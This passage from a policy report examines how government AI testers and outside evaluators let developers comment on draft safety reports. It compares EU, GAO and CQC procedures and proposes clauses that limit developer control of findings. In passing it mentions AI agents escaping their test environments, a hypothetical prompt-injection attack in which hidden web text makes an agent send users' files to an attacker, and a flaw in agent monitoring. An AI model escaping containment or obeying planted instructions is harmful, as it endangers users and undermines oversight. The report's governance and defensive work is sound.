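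The study could not establish whether companies and authors had held the papers back or journals had rejected them, and it didn't examine review rights. But it could measure the distortion because a government agency had kept its own verdict on each trial.

### Does review do less harm to government findings?

Review catches mistakes. Anthropic's comments on METR's October review led to minor changes in wording, clarifications and an improvement in method, according to Jurkovic and colleagues. This is a good argument for letting developers comment on facts, but not for giving them a veto, which isn't needed to correct an error.

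CAISI and UK AISI are publicly funded, which avoids the problem in drug trials and commercial auditing of a client paying for the result. But testers can still come under pressure simply because they depend on developers for access. METR doesn't take developers' fees either. It runs mainly on donations, including money from UK AISI, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use free access and computing credits from developers, and it has said that the need for good relations affected its judgement.

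Government testers need the same access. In September UK AISI was talking with Anthropic daily, as Kelly reported, but it still didn't get Mythos 5.1. Nobody has linked that refusal to an unflattering finding, though it reminded the institute's staff that a company can refuse them access.

Government testers are public employees, so their jobs don't depend on one company's cooperation. But the government still has other interests in the companies, such as the data-centre investment that Britain discussed with OpenAI.

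A third defence is that officials can act on a finding that the public never sees. This answers the concern about a veto well, but it is weaker against selective correction, because testers who accept one-sided corrections will probably put them in the internal version too. It also doesn't address self-restraint if testers have already softened the draft that officials read, and officials learn nothing from a test that was never run.

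The timing of review affects how much government officials learn. Officials who receive only the agreed text learn little more than a member of the public would, but they can see what changed if they also receive the raw scores and the testers' first conclusions before the developer comments.

Critical reports such as UK AISI's on GPT-5.5 and METR's on Anthropic's early warning threshold show that review doesn't always prevent criticism, but they can't show how much stronger the criticism would have been without review. Readers also see only the critical findings that remained after review.

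### Missing evidence on government testers

Most of the evidence that would show whether review changes what CAISI and UK AISI say is in their own files. Neither appears to have published a draft alongside the final report, or a count of how many comments developers made and how many it accepted. It is also unknown how many of their proposed tests developers refused, or how many finished evaluations stayed private because a developer objected.

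UK AISI is particularly well placed to find out because it writes its headline statements before the model arrives. Someone inside the institute could compare those statements with the draft sent to the developer and then with the final report. Changes made before the draft was sent might reveal self-restraint, while later changes would show the effect of review. Some changes would be harmless, since testers can't anticipate everything a model does.

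Even a few reports might be enough to reveal selective correction. Suppose a reviewer found 10 changes that testers had made after developers' comments, and 9 of them made the model look safer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 9 or more would make it look safer about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). The split could also mean that the testers' drafts tended to exaggerate the danger. To find out, the reviewer would have to recheck the results that the developers had not questioned, including the failed runs, for errors.

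A study of whether review changes what testers say would need an outsider with access to confidential drafts, or a government team that does not depend on the developers. It would still miss tests that testers never proposed because they expected the developer to refuse.

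## How do inspectors with legal powers handle comments from those they inspect?

The rules on developer comment in the AI testing agreements aren't public, but other inspectors publish theirs. The European Commission regulates companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries in England. Each has legal powers over the organisations it examines and gives them a chance to respond.

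### The European Commission and AI models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

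Before August the Commission had less access than UK AISI, which relies on voluntary access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, which UK AISI had already tested.

The European Commission can now order a company to provide access. It normally asks for information first, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers don't show whether the company is complying. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

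Under this procedure, the Commission sets the deadline for access and can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, including source code and model weights. It can require the company to stop logging what the testers do, whereas UK AISI can only ask for this. The company must also ensure that technical limits don't seriously hinder the evaluation. Moonshot had no such duty when its hosting of Kimi K3 restricted what the British and American testers could run.

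The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider, looking back at least 12 months. Past work with several developers could count against METR or Apollo Research, but it doesn't automatically exclude them. The company can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

The procedure has no step for the company to comment on draft evaluation results. It gets a formal chance to dispute the results only if the European Commission uses them against it. Under *Article 101*, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and may challenge facts, conclusions or legal reasoning. The Commission can ignore a late reply, but it can extend the deadline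 if the company gives good reasons before it expires.

Article 94 of the Act gives companies a shorter hearing before other measures, such as an order to restrict or withdraw a model. They normally get at least 10 working days, but the Commission can skip the hearing in an emergency.

Once a company has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the evidence. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read much more of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to the company. This could let an outside expert look for faults in secret test questions that the developer's engineers never see. However, the right to see evidence does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and officials might classify the test questions as internal.

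The company's reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". A company that knew of two faults in a test but reported only the one that suited it might break this rule. The Commission would probably have to find out what the company knew. The regulation also sets no specific penalty for an incomplete reply. Still, requiring complete replies addresses selective correction more directly than limiting comments to facts.

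The Commission also makes the final decision on confidentiality. It can require a company to justify each claim that a passage is secret, supply a version without the secrets and briefly describe everything it removed. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission and the company disagree about what is confidential, the company has a week to object, and the Commission can then issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week ahead. In METR's study of research at Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic decided what to remove.

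These detailed rules apply to documents gathered for proceedings that may end in a fine. Article 78 of the Act more broadly requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation, so a model could pass one without the public knowing it took place.

A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase gives the company a reason not to appeal just to gain time.

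### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent others, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

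Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 staff in the office's evaluation unit in July. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but she said the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

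It is less clear whether a formal investigation had begun. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. But in November, Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible later step. Euronews may have used "investigating" to cover requests for information.

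The dispute about the Act's reach affects whether the Commission can demand access to a model before release. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. Under a broad reading of this exemption, the Commission may be able to demand access only from around the time of launch, when the voluntary testers should already have finished. The implementing regulation does let the Commission urgently stop a model from becoming available, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

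No public source reports that by early December the Commission had ordered access to a model for an evaluation, sent a provider preliminary findings under the Act, or fined one. Its written procedure for handling comments therefore appears to be unused.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO usually sends a draft report to the agency it has audited. In its protocols, GAO (2019) promises agencies 7 to 30 calendar days to comment, depending on the work and the needs of Congress. U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* allows more than 30 days only if the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decides that the agency has shown it needs longer and that the extra time is likely to make the report more accurate. If the agency misses the deadline, GAO may not delay the report to wait for its comments.

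An agency can dispute anything in a GAO draft, including the conclusions and recommendations. GAO expects a single position from the whole agency, with reasons for any disagreement. If the draft contains classified or sensitive information, the agency also does a written security review by a deadline that GAO sets. It sends this review with its other comments, but the two have different purposes. An official who objects to an embarrassing sentence must argue that it is wrong or claim in writing that it is sensitive.

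GAO decides what to change in a draft report after the inspected agency comments on it. It normally prints the agency's letter in the final report and responds to the main points. By law, the report must also describe any significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation that resulted from the agency's comments, and give the reasons. The member or committee of Congress that requested the report can check this by asking for the draft once the agency has it.

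Comments changed some of the ratings in a 2007 GAO report on Iraq. Congress had asked GAO whether the Iraqi government had met 18 political, security and economic benchmarks. The Washington Post obtained a draft, and the Pentagon said it had given GAO information that should raise some of the "not met" ratings. The Associated Press reported that the final version rated four benchmarks as partly met, up from two in the draft. GAO still concluded that Iraq had fully met only three.

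The Associated Press also wrote that the White House had strongly resisted the draft. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether GAO responded to new evidence or to pressure, which is why the law requires GAO to explain its changes.

In its 2026 report on chatbots, by contrast, GAO kept its finding about ChatGPT after OpenAI commented. The rules above cover federal agencies, so GAO could decide whether and how to hear from the companies.

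GAO's legal right to information also covers agencies rather than AI developers. If an agency withholds a record, GAO can send a written request to the agency's head, who has 20 days under the U.S. Code to explain. GAO can then report the refusal to the President and others, and eventually sue. This process can be slow and may fail. In *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of the Vice President's energy task force because GAO lacked standing. In 2017, Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue.

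GAO could use the same powers to examine how CAISI handles developers' comments. Some of the files would be classified, so GAO might not be able to publish everything it found.

### The Care Quality Commission

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) gives health and care services one of four ratings, from "inadequate" to "outstanding". Its inspectors can enter premises and demand documents under the Health and Social Care Act 2008. After an inspection, CQC emails the draft report to the person legally responsible for the service, who has 10 working days to comment. CQC's *How to submit factual accuracy comments* explains that CQC extends this deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

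The service can correct simple errors, dispute facts that contributed to a judgement, and point out evidence that the inspectors missed. It must support any dispute over facts with evidence relating to the time of the inspection. It may not use the process to challenge a rating just because it disagrees. Complaints about the inspectors' behaviour and objections to proposed enforcement go through separate procedures.

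In an example from CQC's guidance, a senior member of staff tells an inspector that the service has no safety policy, and the draft report records this. If the service then sends a policy that existed on the day of the inspection, CQC takes it into account in its judgement. If the service writes the policy after the inspection, the final report mentions it, but CQC doesn't normally count it towards the judgement.

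The same approach would work for a developer that says "You tested an old version." If the tester was supposed to have a newer version and received the old one by mistake, the finding may need to change. If the developer says it improved its safeguards after the test, the report can include that claim without altering the result, so readers know about both the weakness and the claimed repair.

Services may need to see some of the evidence to know whether a statement is wrong. CQC doesn't release an inspector's full notes or identify people who reported concerns in confidence, but it will consider giving extracts when the reason for a statement is unclear. A government tester could similarly show a developer the log of one disputed attack and keep the other test questions secret.

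CQC decides which comments to accept. Under its earlier guidance, it had to explain why it rejected a point, and a staff member who had not taken part in the site visit reviewed every response from the service. The High Court had already held, in a case brought by SSP Health, a company that ran doctors' surgeries, that fairness required an independent check when an inspector refused to correct a clear factual error.

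Under the same earlier guidance, CQC could also change a draft rating if a correction showed that the evidence for it was inaccurate or incomplete. This is sensible, because a tester who concedes that half the evidence was faulty can't reasonably keep the same conclusion.

Changes to the overall rating appear to be rare. The *Dash Review* (2024) of CQC, using data that CQC gave the government in June 2024, reports 140 challenges from 684 published assessments, about one for every five. After sharing the draft, CQC changed the overall rating in 7 cases (about 1%) and the score for a category of evidence in 29 (about 4%). If all seven rating changes followed a challenge, about one challenge in 20 led to a new rating.

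These figures suggest that inspected organisations can comment without routinely overturning results. The figures don't show whether the changes made services look better or worse, so they can't rule out selective correction. It's also unclear how many of the unsuccessful challenges were justified.

Organisations also differ in how much they contest. The trade journal HSJ found that one hospital trust had challenged its draft reports in 500 places, while another had made only two challenges. It suggested that some reports might be worse than others, or that some trusts might be more willing to argue. Rich organisations can presumably afford to check more sentences. *CQC challenge success stories*, by Bevan Brittan, a law firm that helps with such challenges, cites HSJ's finding that at least three health service providers improved their overall rating this way in 2018–19.

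A service has fewer options after publication. It can request a review of its rating within 15 working days, in at most 500 words, and only on the grounds that CQC did not follow its rating process, according to the law firm Stephensons. It can also ask a court to review CQC's decision. But Errol Archer, in legal advice for care providers, warns that the earlier chance to correct the draft makes it hard to argue later that CQC acted unlawfully.

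### The three procedures compared

The table shows what happens at each step. The Commission's column covers proceedings that may lead to a fine, because the Commission has no public procedure for comment on an ordinary evaluation.

| Step | European Commission | GAO | CQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the draft | The AI company, which receives preliminary findings | The audited agency, and members of Congress who requested the report | The person legally responsible for the service |
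| Time to reply | At least 21 days | 7 to 30 days, rarely longer | 10 working days |
| What they may dispute | Anything in the findings | Anything in the draft | Facts and missing evidence |
| Who decides | The Commission | GAO | CQC |
| What the public sees | Depends on the Commission; the rules require no evaluation report | The report, usually the agency's reply, and an explanation of significant changes | The report and any rating |
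| Further challenge | Appeal to the Court of Justice against a fine | None under the comment procedure | Narrow rating review, or judicial review |

The Commission gives companies the most rights because its decisions can cost them the most money. GAO can only recommend changes, so an agency that disagrees can ignore the recommendation and defend itself before Congress. CAISI and UK AISI are like GAO in that neither can fine a developer or stop a release, so they have less need for a long hearing. A published finding can still damage a company's sales, however.

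### The cost in time

A formal right to comment can take more time than pre-deployment testing allows. The Commission's minimum of 21 days would take up 70% of the 30-day window in the American order, and CQC's 10 working days would normally take up about half. Both periods are longer than a seven-day window. A tester that copied either one would have to finish testing much earlier or publish its findings after the launch.

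Preparing a case can take far longer than the reply. The EU has enforced its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms with a similar procedure, for longer than the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reported preliminary findings in December 2026, 32 months after the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. Meta still had to read the file and reply. At the same speed, a case that began when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 would reach this stage in August 2027. In 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months.

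The comparison exaggerates the likely delay for a single AI test, since the Meta case concerned the conduct of two huge platforms over several years. But the Commission has also been slow in other cases. Since April 2023 it has opened more than a dozen proceedings under the Digital Services Act and made 20 preliminary findings of breaches, but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Officials tell critics that their decisions must survive in court and that they want better services rather than fines. They recently closed another case after Meta promised changes.

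Two features reduce the harm from delay. The Commission can order urgent interim measures against an AI model before it opens proceedings. In the Meta case, it also announced its preliminary findings before the company replied, so users learned of the suspected problem without having to wait for a final decision. However, early announcements can damage a company's reputation if a finding later turns out to be wrong.

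### What a voluntary agreement could copy

CAISI and UK AISI could adopt most of these rules on comments without a new law. They and the company need only agree on a date when the comment period ends, whether or not the company has replied. Testers can ask for evidence with each correction, have a colleague outside the test team judge disputed points, and record later repairs separately from the result. They can also publish the company's reply and explain significant changes, unless the agreement lets the company block this.

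Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent AI evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. No comment procedure changes that. It takes a law to impose serious consequences on a company that refuses or withdraws access. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but doesn't oblige any developer to use them.

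The AI Act gives the EU dependable access mainly to models that companies want to sell in Europe. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the EU's rules might not have applied to it. Companies can also delay a European release to avoid an inspection. Even so, the EU's access is more dependable than a voluntary tester's.

A tester doesn't need a law to enforce a deadline for comments, because it can publish its findings when the deadline passes. But it needs one to enforce a deadline for handing over the model, because without the model it has no findings to publish. The EU can fine a company that misses its deadline for giving access.

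A contract could send disputes to an independent arbitrator, but only a law can create a new right of appeal to a court. Developers may already have some protection in Britain, where courts can review how public bodies treat the organisations they report on, as in the SSP Health case. It is uncertain whether a court would review how a public body treated a developer in a voluntary test.

A law can also protect testers from their own government. GAO works for Congress, so the White House can't order it to stop publishing, and only Congress can amend the statute that requires GAO to explain changes. CAISI has no similar protection, and no agreement with a developer could have prevented the White House from halting its reports in June 2026.

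## What terms would let developers correct errors without controlling the result?

Several groups have proposed terms that would let a developer point out mistakes in a test report without deciding what the report concludes. They mostly had private evaluators in mind, but CAISI and UK AISI could adopt nearly all of the terms by agreement.

### The published proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard. In 2026 the forum also set minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a company, including full editorial control and no payment that depends on the result.

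Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give more detailed advice on such evaluators in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, including their security and decision-making as well as their models. METR's past arrangements with developers also provide a template.

The Federation of American Scientists wants to amend the White House scheme under Executive Order 14409 so that federally funded research centres check the government's tests and NIST publishes criteria for choosing trusted partners.

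| Proposal | Access | Developer's comments | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Near-final models and versions without safeguards; the report admits any shortfall | Developer sees the report before publication | Protected intellectual property and dangerous details | Tester writes its own report and publishes corrections later if needed |
| Charnock and colleagues | The same as the company's own risk staff; a refusal needs a specific reason | Limited time to point out factual errors | Narrow grounds; tester states whether removals affect the conclusions | Detailed report at least every three months, and a published response from the developer |
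| Brundage and colleagues | In proportion to the audit; a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site | Structured chance to correct factual errors | Public version may be redacted or summarised | Full version goes to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public evidence | Companies received private reports | Companies approved which non-public evidence appeared | METR controlled its conclusions |
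| Federation of American Scientists | Up to 30 days, as in the order | Not part of its amendments | Not part of its amendments | NIST publishes the criteria for trusted partners |

The proposals for evaluators would all let a company protect its secrets but not control the conclusions. SecureBio says this most bluntly, writing that developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

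That rule doesn't stop a company from blocking a whole report. SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's risk report, though that review was a different kind of work from the model tests SecureBio's principles cover. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause", under which a developer could block the findings but the evaluator could still publish the purpose and dates of its visit. They accept that this would keep bad results from the public and conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers can't block their findings.

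"Narrow" also needs a clearer definition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Three of these categories are fairly easy to recognise, but "commercially sensitive" could cover any result that might lose the company a customer.

### A set of seven clauses

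The following clauses combine these ideas into an agreement for a government tester. The deadlines are examples.

| Clause | Purpose | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment period.** The developer has five working days to comment on a draft. Silence counts as no objection. | Gives the developer time to find errors | A company delays a report by not replying |
| **Written comments and a log.** The tester records each comment, its answer and any change to the text. | Shows how the draft became the final report | The text softens and nobody can tell why |
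| **Closed list of redaction grounds.** The developer may request removal only for a reason on the list. | Protects real secrets | "Confidential" comes to mean "embarrassing" |
| **Statement of removals.** Where something material is missing, the report gives the ground and names who asked. | Tells readers how far to rely on the text | Readers mistake a partial report for a full one |
| **Printed reply.** The developer's response appears with the report. | Lets the company disagree in public | The tester puts the company's arguments into its own findings to keep the peace |
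| **Neutral decision.** Someone whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes about redaction in three working days. | Gives a quick answer from a person with no stake in it | The developer alone decides what is secret |
| **Disclosure of lost access.** The tester may reveal that a developer refused, narrowed or ended access. | Makes missing tests visible | A company avoids a bad result by leaving quietly |

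The comment period should delay only publication. If the tester sends the draft to the developer and to other officials on the same day, both can act on it before the model's release, even if the five-day comment period ends after the launch. Comments then don't have to take time from experiments. The tester needs to keep access to the model until it has answered the last comment, because checking a claimed error may require rerunning a test.

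Counting a developer's silence as no objection might also protect the staff. A NIST scientist who publishes a company's secret can face prosecution, and a signed agreement would be evidence that the company had a chance to object. A developer that misses the deadline can still report a mistake, and the tester can publish a correction, as SecureBio does.

The log is mainly a defence against selective correction. When the tester accepts that a fault caused one of the model's successes, it should look for similar faults among the failures and record what it finds. In Britain the log could begin with the headline statements that UK AISI drafts in advance, so that it would also show where the institute held back on its own. To discourage such self-restraint, Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed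 or one of its competitors. The drawback of rotation is that each new team has to learn the company's systems.

Amodei's four grounds are a reasonable start for the closed list if the commercial one is narrower. For that ground, the developer would have to state in writing that the information isn't public and explain how a competitor could use it. The list also needs a ground for unrepaired weaknesses, with an end date. The tester would decide for itself whether to leave out details that could help an attacker.

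A second list should contain facts that nobody may remove. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and the contexts to which its results apply. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to specify the version tested, what the evaluators excluded and how the exclusions limit the conclusion. SecureBio discloses its settings and how long it had the model. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a precedent for protecting such facts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues.

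The neutral person should rule only on whether a passage fits a ground on the list. If the two sides disagree about whether a finding is right, the tester decides and the developer puts its objection in the printed reply. Otherwise the neutral person would end up deciding every disputed finding. In the United States, this person could come from one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has in mind, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they depend on federal money rather than developers' money. A developer might therefore ask for someone else if it expected the government to press for publication.

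The clause on lost access works best if the tester has announced what it wants to examine. METR has published the questions about internal AI development that it thinks the public needs answered, and has proposed how companies could help it answer them. Anyone can now check which companies take part. UK AISI can't publish its test questions, but it could publish a list of subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons, and mark which ones each company allowed.

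### A developer calls the test budget a trade secret

The following two disputes are invented. In each, the developer comments on the tester's draft by the fifth working day, and the tester answers by the seventh. If the developer accepts the answer, the report appears on the eighth. Otherwise, the dispute goes to the neutral on the eighth, the ruling comes by the eleventh, and the report appears on the twelfth.

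Suppose testers report in a draft that an unreleased model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each attack. They also report that an attack that reached the limit cost $4,000. The developer asks them to remove the token limit and the cost, calling the test budget a trade secret.

The developer is right about the cost. Anyone could divide $4,000 by 100 million tokens and learn, before the company has announced a price, that it plans to charge $40 per million. A competitor could use that figure to undercut it.

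The company is wrong to call the token limit its secret, because the testers chose it. Readers also need the limit, because a model that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, and they can't compare a score of 6 out of 10 with another model's score unless they know how many tokens each model could use. The test's settings, including this limit, belong on the list of facts that nobody may remove.

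The neutral therefore keeps the limit and removes the cost until the launch, when the price becomes public. The tester notes in the report that it removed the cost at the developer's request and that this doesn't affect the conclusion. The report appears on the twelfth working day, four days later than it would have without the dispute. The tester could have avoided this delay by offering to drop the cost when it answered the comments.

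The case would be harder if the developer had given the testers a secret mode in which the model works on a problem for far longer than it does in any product on sale, because the token budget would reveal the mode. The neutral party could replace the exact number with "more than 10 million tokens", but the report would have to say that the removal was material, because readers could no longer make a proper comparison.

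### A finding describes a weakness that nobody has repaired

In the second dispute, the testers find that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent send its user's files to an attacker. The attack works in 40 of 100 attempts, and the developer's current product has the same flaw. The developer asks the testers to withhold the whole report until it has fixed the agent, but it doesn't give a date.

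Under the closed list, the tester can hold back an unrepaired weakness for up to 30 days after it sends the draft. The list doesn't cover the rest of the report, so the neutral rejects the wider request. The report appears on the twelfth working day with its other findings and the developer's reply. It states that the tester is withholding one security finding and gives that finding's publication date. It doesn't name the feature, since that would show attackers where to look.

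Repairs can be quick, as OpenAI's were in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that METR had found in the monitoring of its internal agents. These repairs may have been unusually easy. If the developer in this example finishes its repair in two weeks, the testers repeat the attack on the new version and publish both results as soon as the report is ready. If the attack now works in 2 of 100 attempts, readers learn that the repair helped but is incomplete.

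If the flaw remains after 30 days, the tester publishes the flaw's existence and success rate so that customers can switch the feature off. The neutral may keep the method secret for another 30 days. After that, the developer has no say, and the tester publishes the method unless it judges that the details would still help attackers, for example because they work on other companies' agents.

This timetable is risky because customers who don't read test reports will keep using the feature, while attackers will have learned that there is something worth looking for. But if the developer could move the deadline whenever it asked for more time, it would lose one of its main reasons to hurry.

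### Developers may leave

These clauses cannot make a company join a voluntary scheme or stay in it. Charnock and colleagues expect that redaction rights, and especially an exit clause, would make developers more willing to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly sought strict editorial control over embedded evaluators, and a government that offered the seven clauses might face the same demand.

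Companies have, however, accepted some of these terms in their agreements with METR and Apollo Research. They would probably agree to the comment period, printed reply and neutral decision, which protect the company as well as the tester. The closed list is the term they are most likely to reject, because it takes away a power they have in some of their other contracts.

If the tester has to make a concession, it could offer ten working days for comment instead of five. This would delay the public report by a week but wouldn't change its contents. An exit clause would deprive customers of the finding as much in a government agreement as in a nonprofit's, though officials would still have it.

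A company with a choice of testers can also favour the one with the most lenient terms. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms for auditors to prevent this. CAISI and UK AISI could offer identical clauses, but governments don't seem close to doing so. UK AISI reported that a discussion of good testing practice left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a template for their reports should be.

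The clause on lost access has to remain in force after the agreement ends, or a company could escape it by leaving. The government needs no such clause for a company that never signed, because it has not promised that company confidentiality.

A developer would achieve less by leaving a voluntary testing agreement if Congress made outside assessment compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, which would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A developer that expects such a law has some reason to help shape the voluntary terms, since they might become the model for it.

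### Small changes can reveal secrets

A record of what a tester removed can reveal the removed information. If a published log showed that "trained partly on simulated networks" had become "trained partly on [removed]", a competitor would learn that the training data was worth hiding, and might work out what it was from an earlier leak or a job advertisement.

Even the existence of a test can be sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists the timing of an evaluation and the name of the developer among its most restricted information when the model isn't public. If CAISI announced that a company had refused it access to an unreleased model, the announcement would reveal that the model existed.

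Three of the clauses would therefore have to be weakened. The tester would keep the full log of comments in its files, where the neutral party, an auditor or a legislative committee could read it, and would publish only totals: how many comments arrived, how many it accepted, and how many of the resulting changes made the model look safer. For each passage it removed, the tester would state the ground and the effect on the conclusion without describing the passage. It would disclose a refusal once the model was on sale, or in a yearly count for models that never reach the market. The comment period, the list of grounds, the printed reply and the neutral party's decision could stay as they are, though the tester would have to check the reply for other people's secrets.

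The tester's own secrets limit how much it can show a developer that wants to check a score. SecureBio reports summary statistics so that companies can't identify and practise particular tasks, and it doesn't share the solutions to its private tests. The neutral could examine a disputed question on the developer's behalf. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for companies' secrets, in which a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site.

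### The government can withhold the finding itself

The strongest objection to these terms is that they wouldn't fully constrain the government. An agreement between CAISI and a company doesn't bind the White House, as the June 2026 halt showed. Officials could also classify a finding on the day the comment period ended.

If no report were published, the comment period, the list, the log and the neutral decision would still make the version that officials read more accurate and leave a record of who asked for each change. The printed reply and the statement of removals would have no effect, because they would appear only in a published report. The clause on lost access would also fail if officials told the tester to keep quiet, as they might if the government itself had asked a company to withhold a model from a foreign tester.

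Two additional terms would help a little. Brundage and colleagues want the company's board and executives to receive the full report, so that people outside government with the power to delay a launch would know the result. The agreement could also let the company publish the complete, unedited findings if the government had not published them within 60 days and had not classified them. Companies would mostly publish favorable results, but some findings would reach the public in the testers' own words rather than the company's.

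Otherwise, the main protection is the staff's own rights. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve any whistleblowing rights evaluators have and make exceptions to confidentiality so that they can report serious risks to the authorities. A government tester would need the same exception to its confidentiality obligations to its own department. For classified findings, the exception could cover only reports to officials and legislators who are legally allowed to receive them.
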